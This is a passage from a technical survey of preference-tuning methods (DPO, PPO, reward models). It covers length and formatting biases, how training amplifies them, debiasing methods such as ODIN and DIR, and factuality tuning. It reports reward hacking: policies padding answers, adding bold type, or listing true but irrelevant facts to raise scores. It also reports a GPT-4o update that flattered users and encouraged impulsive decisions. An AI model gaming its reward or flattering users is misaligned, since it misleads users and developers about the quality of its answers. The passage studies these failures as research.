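They compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL. REBEL fits the difference between two answers' implicit rewards to the difference between their scores. All four methods learned from the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose developers had trained it to counteract length bias. QRPO and REBEL used its scores, while DPO and SimPO used only which of the two answers scored higher.

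Matrenok and colleagues then plotted the implicit reward of each trained model's own answers against their length, relative to other answers to the same prompt. DPO's implicit reward rose with length, as in Park and colleagues' study. SimPO's length normalisation made its answers shorter on average, but its implicit reward rose just as steeply with length. The trend was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL.

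They conjecture that this happens because converting scores into pairs removes the reward model's protection against length bias. A near-tie and a clear win get the same label, so if length decides many near-ties, those pairs count as much as the clear wins.

Converting scores into preference labels cannot create a length bias if the scores are completely independent of length, because the labels will be too. Fixed targets, which QRPO and REBEL use, may still help. DPO and SimPO can always lower their loss on a correctly ranked pair by widening the margin, and adding length is one way to widen it. QRPO and REBEL penalize overshooting the target. Fisch and colleagues similarly report that fitting the implicit reward to a reward model's scores did better than DPO when the preference data were biased.

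The comparison does not isolate the effect of the conversion, because each of the four models was the best from its own search over training settings. A more direct test would be to train DPO and REBEL on the same answers with the same $\beta$, then measure the length of the trained models' answers and how their implicit rewards vary with length.

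## How reward models learn the attribute and reinforcement learning amplifies it

In RLHF, the reward model learns a bias toward some length or style from the preference pairs. The developer then searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, using either best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, or reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself and so passes the bias on to it. Both methods can reach answers unlike any that the labellers compared.

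### From a slight skew to a strong correlation

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how length affects both reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in a dialogue, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instructions determined which reply was labelled as preferred.

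The table compares a rule that always picks the longer answer with a trained reward model. The last column gives the average correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the length rule | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

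WebGPT has the weakest skew toward long answers, yet its reward model follows length most closely. Part of the reason is that the labels contain a lot of randomness, which a reward model can't learn to predict. If people choose the longer answer 56% of the time, length explains very little about any single choice. But the model's scores reflect only the patterns it could find in the labels, and length may account for most of those. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer achieves half of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

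Singhal and colleagues also recorded the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which suggests that the model learned little from them. When the model scored one answer far above the other, the higher-scoring answer was usually longer, even when the model preferred the wrong answer. This fits the earlier example, in which a model that measures quality imprecisely relies on an attribute it can measure exactly. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate.

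The direction of the length bias depends on the data. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons gave scores that had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen answers.

A reward model can learn a preference that runs against the labellers' own. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the five attributes they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences, but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

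### A few hundred pairs are enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how little data it takes to give a reward model a formatting bias. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed those containing the format being studied. Then they added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the chosen one had bold type or a list. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind, where a model with no formatting bias would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

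| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Picks the bold version | Picks the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The 0.7% share is at most about 500 pairs. That figure makes the reward model sound more fragile than it is, because the other 99.3% of pairs contained no evidence about bold type. The bold response won every pair in which bold appeared, so logistic regression would increase the weight on bold without limit. Real datasets are larger and less one-sided, but they can also contain few examples of a given format, and then a few hundred pairs determine how the model scores it.

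A win rate of 88% means that bold type nearly always raises the score, but it doesn't measure by how much. A reward model is deterministic, so if bold type adds even a hundredth of a point to every answer, the bold version wins 100% of comparisons with an otherwise identical answer.

FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, learned a stronger preference for bold type than its training data contained. It was trained on a public collection of 700,000 pairs in which 2.40% of chosen answers and 1.74% of rejected ones had bold type. If bold type occurs independently in the two answers of a pair, the bold answer wins about 58% of the pairs where only one has it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a bonus of only about 0.33 points. Zhang and colleagues found that FsfairX chose the bold version 95.5% of the time when nothing else differed.

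### What the search adds

A bonus of 0.33 points has little effect on a single comparison, but the exponential in the optimal policy magnifies it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of a bold answer by about 26. If the starting policy uses bold type in 5% of its answers and bold type is unrelated to everything else the reward model scores, the optimal policy uses it in 58% of its answers.

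For an attribute that varies continuously, such as length, the effect depends on its correlation with the score. Suppose that length and score are normally distributed among a policy's answers to one prompt, with correlation $\rho$. If a search finds answers whose scores average $k$ standard deviations above the mean, their lengths average

$$\rho\, k$$

standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-5 selection has a $k$ of about 1.2, and best-of-256 selection about 2.8. With a correlation of just 0.3, best-of-256 therefore lengthens answers by about 0.85 standard deviations.

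Reinforcement learning can go much further. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has a $k$ of 10. The starting policy would practically never write the answers this policy gives, so nobody could have compared them. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the policy toward answers where the reward model has no data and must extrapolate.

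In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n selection increased bold type and lists less than the reward model's win rates might suggest. The reward model, which had both planted biases, scored the bold version of an answer higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time. Selecting from 256 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instead of taking one at random, raised the share with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The extra score for bold type or lists was probably small compared with other differences in score between answers. Best-of-n also can't produce an answer with bold type if none of the 256 candidates has it.

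### How much of PPO's gain was length

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against their three reward models with PPO. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. If the reward rises only because answers get longer, answers move between groups but the average reward within each group stays the same.

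They also ran PPO with no reward model at all. The reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which depends only on the number of tokens $|y|$ and is highest at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. To compare the results with the starting model, they used a simulated panel of 12 AI annotators on 500 prompts per dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
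|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens after PPO with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Tokens after PPO with the length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The estimate that 2% came from other changes is imprecise, because few answers from before and after PPO fell into the same length groups. With three times the KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the estimate was 15%. The share unrelated to length was high on Stack because the researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens, which left the starting model little room to write more.

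A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that PPO relied on length even more than the reward models did. In the normal model above, length accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the gain in score, so the correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 would give shares of 52%, 30% and 45%. The measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%. This is probably because a policy can always lengthen an answer by continuing to write, but can't make it more accurate without more knowledge. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about formatting.

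With 500 prompts, the differences between the learned reward and the length-only reward, which ignores content, are too small to matter. The AI annotators' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and took the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while length-only PPO won 56% with an average of 118 tokens.

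The researchers suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the reference model, so a policy kept close to that model must lengthen its answers with something more like real detail. When they removed the penalty, answers on RLCD grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

### Interventions on training and on the reward model

Singhal and colleagues first tried to stop the lengthening during PPO. They raised the KL penalty, left long answers out of training, subtracted a penalty for length, and rescaled the rewards in each batch. None of these changes brought answers back to their original length. All of them lowered the final reward, and in several runs the reward did not rise.

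Of the interventions, rescaling on WebGPT was the most useful. It cut answers from 230 to 128 tokens, and annotators preferred the shorter answers to standard PPO's 49% of the time, so the roughly 100 extra tokens had added nothing they valued. But length still accounted for about the same proportion of the gain as before. The interventions mostly made PPO optimise less, rather than optimise for other qualities.

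The researchers then changed the reward model's training data. In the "balanced" setting, they removed pairs until the chosen answer was longer by any given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. In the "mismatched pairs" setting, they added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. In the "low-confidence pairs" setting, they trained only on pairs that an earlier reward model had ranked with low confidence.

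| Reward model training | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: correlation | Stack: accuracy | Stack: correlation | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |

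Length balancing left the WebGPT reward model's accuracy less than three percentage points above chance. It worked well on Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time. The Stack votes evidently contained something besides length for the model to learn.

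On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that the length bias may be hard to eliminate there. But if the helpful replies contain more detail, a reward model that scored only detail would still score longer replies higher.

Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. In these pairs, an answer to the wrong question is always labeled worse, however long it is, so the reward model must use the prompt to predict the label. On WebGPT, policies trained with this reward model matched standard PPO with answers of 139 tokens instead of 230, but on RLCD answers grew longer and did worse.

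### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on the three datasets, which allows a direct comparison of the two routes.

| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after DPO | Tokens after PPO | Accuracy of DPO's implicit reward | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 | 78% | 80% |
| Stack | 203 | 248 | 257 | 62% | 70% |
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 | 57% | 62% |

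DPO and PPO both lengthened answers on every dataset, so the bias does not require an explicit reward model. DPO added 9 tokens on RLCD and 64 on WebGPT, while PPO added 35 and 130. On Stack, both methods reached the 256-token limit, so little can be learned from comparing them there.

DPO's smaller increases do not show that it is safer, because the comparison did not match how far each method moved the policy from the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ or longer training could have changed the order. In Park and colleagues' experiments, DPO doubled the length of answers. DPO's implicit reward was also less accurate on held-out pairs in all three rows, so a better model of labellers' preferences does not explain its shorter answers.

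In RLHF, a developer can test the reward model before using it to train the policy. The developer can give it two versions of an answer that differ only in length, see which one it scores higher, and correct or replace it if necessary. With DPO, the developer can query the implicit reward only after training has changed the policy, and a preference for length may appear only on answers the new policy writes.

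A separate reward model also allows cross-checking. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. Anthropic then trained the policy against one model and scored the results with both. If the policy exploits a quirk of the first model, the second should give it a lower score than the first does. But both models will reward a bias that runs through the whole dataset, because it is in both halves.

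PPO generates thousands of new answers during training and scores them with the reward model, so it can find and exploit errors in that model that a fixed set of pairs would never reveal.

### Repeated rounds

DPO can also use a reward model. In iterative or online DPO, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a single round of DPO and with PPO, using the reward model whose training data included 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The single round used 60,000 prompts, and the iterative version used three sets of 20,000. The starting model was a lightly trained Llama-3-8B that hardly ever used bold.

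| Training | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

After its first round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had about as much formatting as the single round on 60,000. Repeating the cycle therefore affected formatting much more than tripling the number of prompts did.

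Zhang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since each new policy offers the reward model more formatted answers to choose from. The way they reset the reference model probably contributed. After each round, the latest policy became the new reference, so the KL penalty no longer counted the distance already travelled. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

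$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,k\, r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. The real effect was weaker. The single round multiplied the odds of bold type by about 12, and three such steps would have taken its share to 86% instead of 27%.

The planted pairs may not be the only cause of the bold type. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model that used bold type in 41.5% of its answers. Other researchers had trained it by iterative DPO from the same starting point, with a reward model built on a larger collection of preference data.

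The rising win rates are not clear evidence of improvement either, because the length-controlled score does not adjust for formatting and its judge was again a GPT-4 model. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version of an answer with bold text in 89.5% of comparisons, with ties counted as half.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, observed a similar drift in a wider set of features, including conciseness, tone and level of background knowledge. With each round, the features that distinguished the preferred answers moved further from those in the original human data. Their method adds a system prompt to each new prompt to request particular features, chosen so that the overall mixture matches the human data. It raised the length-controlled win rate by about two points more than iterative DPO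 did.

### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has described the same kind of failure in ChatGPT. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and within days users were getting answers that flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too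 much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's testing did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, since the model had learned to maximise user ratings, among other signals, and would therefore please users in a test as well.

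This is OpenAI's early assessment, not an experiment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal. Users also give a thumbs-up to a single answer rather than choosing between two. Still, the account matches what Sharma and colleagues found in preference pairs, where agreement with the user predicted which answer people chose.

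A 2026 case involved ChatGPT models that had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures for no obvious reason. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, which summarises OpenAI's findings, reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit came from training an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

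The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit beyond the personality that OpenAI had rewarded for it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing the creature words. But removing a faulty reward does not undo what models have already learned from it. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

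Users and employees noticed the goblins because goblins are conspicuous. An extra 30 words per answer, or slightly more confidence than the evidence supports, would be much harder to spot.

### Separate scores for quality and format

Because the reward model is separate from the policy, developers can try to remove its bias before reinforcement learning begins. Newer reward models still need this correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the style of particular models and the order of answers.

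ODIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to correct length bias, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to formatting. Write $r^A$ for the quality score, $r^D$ for the format score, and $c$ for the number of bold words or list items in an answer. The two scores together have to predict the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r^A_w + r^D_w - r^A_l - r^D_l\big)\big].$$

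A second term decides which score accounts for the formatting:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \big|\rho(r^A, c)\big| - \rho(r^D, c),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with formatting and the format score follows it closely. The developer then throws the format score away and trains the policy on the quality score alone. (The paper says that its tests used $r^D$, which must be a slip, since training ties that score to the formatting.)

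Bold type appears in so few answers that many batches contain none, and a correlation with a list of zeros is undefined. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method anyway, accuracy on a test of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 63.3%. Grouping the pairs that contain bold type and skipping the second term elsewhere raised accuracy to 72.5%.

The method assumes that zero correlation means no influence. That holds for a linear relationship, but a reward model could score medium-length answers above both short and long ones and still show no correlation between score and length.

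### Hiding the attribute from the reward model

DIR is designed to deal with such cases. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information instead of correlation. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship, and it is zero only when they are independent. Their objective is to maximise

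$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $b$ is the unwanted attribute and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to suppress it. The usual reward-model loss takes care of the first term. The second is impossible to calculate exactly, so Li and colleagues use an upper bound. For each pair, they take the reward model's internal representation of the chosen answer and subtract that of the rejected one, giving $\Delta h$. A small classifier $q$ then tries to guess $b$ from $\Delta h$, for example whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The penalty over a batch of $B$ pairs is

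$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The penalty is large when the classifier predicts a pair's own label better than it predicts the labels of other pairs in the batch. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. If even a well-trained classifier can't tell which answer is longer, the score can't depend on which one is longer.

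In Zhang and colleagues' formatting test, both corrections removed nearly all of the bias. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, excluding pairs where formatting could affect the result.

| Reward model | Picks bold | Picks list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
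| All formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

Deleting every pair with formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. DIR has higher reported scores than the two-score method on three of the four accuracy measures, but the comparison may not be fair. The first three rows match Zhang and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. Zhang and colleagues' models started from Llama 3, while DIR started from the newer Llama 3.1.

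DIR reduced the dependence on length much less. Li and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork pairs and measured the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark. It was 0.533 for the standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they tested. Length still explained 22% of the variance in scores, down from 28%. Some of that may be legitimate if the longer answers on the benchmark are better. The classifier may also miss part of the relationship because it uses only which answer is longer, not by how much.

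The standard reward model favoured long answers even though the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained with the usual loss tend to learn simple patterns. But the averages don't show how often the longer answer was chosen, and it may still have won most pairs.

After PPO with the DIR reward model, Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers of 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. It averaged 66.2 over nine benchmarks, against the baseline's 62.8, but three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test on which the baseline did unusually badly. A less heavily trained Llama 3 model had a similar gain, spread more evenly across the benchmarks. Li and colleagues also added the penalty to DPO, where it shortened answers by 2% for one model and 7% for the other, and raised both models' win rates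 by at least five points.

In a test of sycophancy, the sentence "Yes, you are right." was added to the start of one answer in 80% of the training pairs, and that answer was the chosen one in 70% of those pairs. The sentence was then added to rejected answers in a test set. The standard reward model's accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 79.7%, while DIR's dropped only from 87.2% to 86.2%. Real flattery is much harder to target than a fixed sentence, because it has no single wording and a developer would first have to label it.

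Correcting two biases at once weakened each correction slightly. In the same setting, DIR lowered the correlation with length from 0.467 to 0.408 when applied to length alone, and to 0.424 when applied to both length and sycophancy. Accuracy on the sycophancy test was 86.2% when DIR targeted sycophancy alone and 85.1% when it targeted both.

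## When shorter answers win for the wrong reason

Most experiments on length concern answers that grow longer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, makes the same observation. Preference data can also reward brevity when the developer wanted something else, but far fewer experiments have tested this.

The clearest demonstration uses a subset of UltraFeedback pairs that researchers selected so that the shorter answer always won. Most other measurements come from attempts to make models more factual, and their results are mixed. No published experiment appears to show that tuning a model for judgement or argument quality mainly made it more concise.

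### Fewer claims, fewer errors

A model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong. In factuality training, researchers usually sample several answers to a question, split each one into separate claims and check the claims automatically. The answer with the larger share of correct claims becomes the chosen one. This share, called precision, ignores how much the answer covers:

| Answer | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision |
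|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Same answer without the errors | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Only the three safest claims | 3 | 0 | 100% |

A developer would want the second answer, which is shorter than the first only because the errors are gone. The third omits 12 correct claims but scores just as well. It is also easier to write, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 50 claims is free of errors only 8% of the time.

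Short answers gain a further advantage when developers keep only the most precise of several. Suppose every claim has an 80% chance of being correct, however long the answer is. An answer with five claims is entirely correct 33% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 1% of the time. If one short answer is compared with one long answer, the short one is more precise in only about 53% of pairs that aren't ties. But if a developer samples five answers of each length and keeps the most precise of the ten, that answer is short more than 80% of the time.

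The least precise of the ten answers is usually short too, because two errors in a five-claim answer lower its precision to 60%. Imitating the best answers should therefore shorten a model's output more than training on pairs of the best and worst answers.

Real claims also differ in difficulty, so a model can raise its precision by stopping after the facts it knows best. Whether the more factual answers are shorter depends on the model. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that preferred answers were generally shorter for Phi-3 and longer for Llama 3. Balancing the lengths led models to make more claims but lowered their precision.

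### Early factuality tuning

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues applied DPO to this problem in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography by precision. One scoring method checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other used a model's confidence, measured by turning each claim into a question, sampling 20 answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the average number of claims in biographies of people outside the training set.

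| Model | Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Before DPO | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama 1 | DPO, Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 1 | DPO, confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 | Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 | DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 | DPO, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 |

The confidence scores cut the number of claims Llama 1 made from about 26 to 14. The model mainly dropped errors, keeping nearly 11 correct claims and only three wrong ones, though it also dropped about three correct claims. Removing claims at random until 14 remained would have left about seven correct and six wrong, so brevity alone can't explain the improvement.

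With the Wikipedia scores, both models made more correct claims than before, and Llama 2 made more claims overall. So a score that leaves out the number of claims doesn't always shorten answers.

The training also changed the style, though the researchers had scored only factual accuracy. The tuned models wrote simpler, more direct sentences, and GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama 1 less conversational on 31 of 40 questions.

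In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) moved from single tasks to general instructions, using Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They trained one model only on factuality pairs. Its biographies became about 5% shorter, and they contained fewer correct claims (down from 21.1 to 19.8) and fewer wrong ones (down from 26.8 to 23.9). Its answers on the three other test sets became 21 to 29% longer. On one of these, a set of factual questions, correct claims rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5, and wrong claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0.

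One reason may be that Lin and colleagues discarded factuality pairs whose two answers differed widely in how well they followed the instruction. This would have removed many pairs in which a bare answer beat a full one.

Their complete method combined factuality pairs with ordinary ones. In one example, they asked for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, whom the model probably knew little about. The model with standard training wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while theirs wrote a fairly short one. A short answer is appropriate there, and a developer who made it as long as the standard model's would probably bring back the errors.

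### Precision as the only reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Their results only partly support this. They trained models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged the results over six sets of factual questions, and used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's.

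| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

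The loss of detail appears in the first stage of training, when the model imitated the most precise of ten answers to each question. Precision rose by 11 points, but the number of correct claims fell by a quarter. This fits the calculation above, in which picking the most precise answer favours short answers.

For DPO, the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, because they expected the more factual answers to be shorter and DPO to learn from that difference. The trained model made more correct claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 38% of the time, so matching the lengths did not prevent a loss of quality. The researchers didn't report a run without length matching, so we can't tell how much DPO would shorten answers when trained on unmatched pairs.

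Precision alone did not reduce detail in reinforcement learning, where the number of correct claims rose to 30. The exact form of the reward may be one reason. For an answer with $F$ correct claims out of $T$, it was

$$\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

Chen and colleagues added the 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. If every claim is correct, a one-claim answer scores 0.50, a three-claim answer scores 0.75 and a fifteen-claim answer scores 0.94.

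The model instead raised its score with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made the problem worse, and rewarding relevance largely solved it. Chen and colleagues had no human evaluation, so all these figures come from automatic judges.

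*InFact* (2025) trains models to be informative as well as correct. Without the informativeness training, its 3-billion-parameter model had lower precision and lower recall (the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes).

Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of everything in a rejected answer, including its true sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) learns only from the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer, so the model no longer learns to avoid the true sentences in a long rejected answer.

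### Refusals, edits and padding

Harmlessness data can reward brevity because declining a request takes fewer words than carrying it out. Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. One answer declines in 20 words and the other gives 200 words of instructions. The labeller correctly chooses the refusal, but a preference for short answers would explain that choice too. A model that learned to be brief might give a curt or evasive reply to a harmless question about how locks work.

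Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model favoured short answers, but this doesn't show that a policy trained on such data answers harmless questions too briefly. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that obviously bad rejected answers may teach a model coarse refusal or format preferences, but not subtle truthfulness. It reports no measurements either. Pairs in which a long, helpful refusal is chosen over short harmful instructions would make brevity a weaker clue to the preferred answer.

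Edited answers can create a similar skew. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, teaching assistants see two AI-written comments on a student's work and can pick one, edit it or write their own. DPO then trains the model on their preferences.

Suppose an editor corrects a date in an answer and also deletes three sentences of background. The correction changes only a few tokens, while the deletion removes perhaps 60. If the edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one, DPO makes all 60 less likely and an earlier ending more likely. The developer may have wanted the model to learn accuracy, but most of the difference between the answers comes from the deletion. Comparing answer lengths before and after editing would reveal this skew.

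An AI judge's instructions can bias it toward shorter answers. Asking for concision can help, as it did in Rafailov and colleagues' comparison of summaries, but a judge told to penalise padding may also penalise information that is essential to only some readers, such as a warning that a drug is unsafe during pregnancy.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes overly long or redundant answers in its factuality training. It combines this penalty with a checklist of facts and a reward model for general quality, so training does not reward brevity alone.

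### Training for brevity on purpose

Sometimes brevity is the intended property. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and developers want to shorten these chains to cut costs. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LCPO.

They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 mathematics problems and kept the problems that the model always solved. For each problem, the shortest solution became the chosen answer and the longest became the rejected one. Both were correct, so correctness could not explain the label. The loss uses the average probability per token, $p(y) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$, and has no reference model:

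$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

About 400 preference pairs were enough to shorten a 7-billion-parameter model's output by an average of 54% on six mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy changing by between −2.7 and +2.2 points. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs shortened solutions by only 33 to 37% on the two benchmarks where the researchers compared the methods.

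Hong and colleagues also trained on the problems they had set aside. The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, show what happens when brevity and correctness go together:

| Problems used for training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 4,223 | 92.2% |
| Always solved | Shortest, correct | Longest, correct | 2,033 | 91.4% |
| Sometimes solved | Shortest correct | Longest wrong | 2,468 | 91.8% |
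| Never solved | Shortest, wrong | Longest, wrong | 3,130 | 92.0% |

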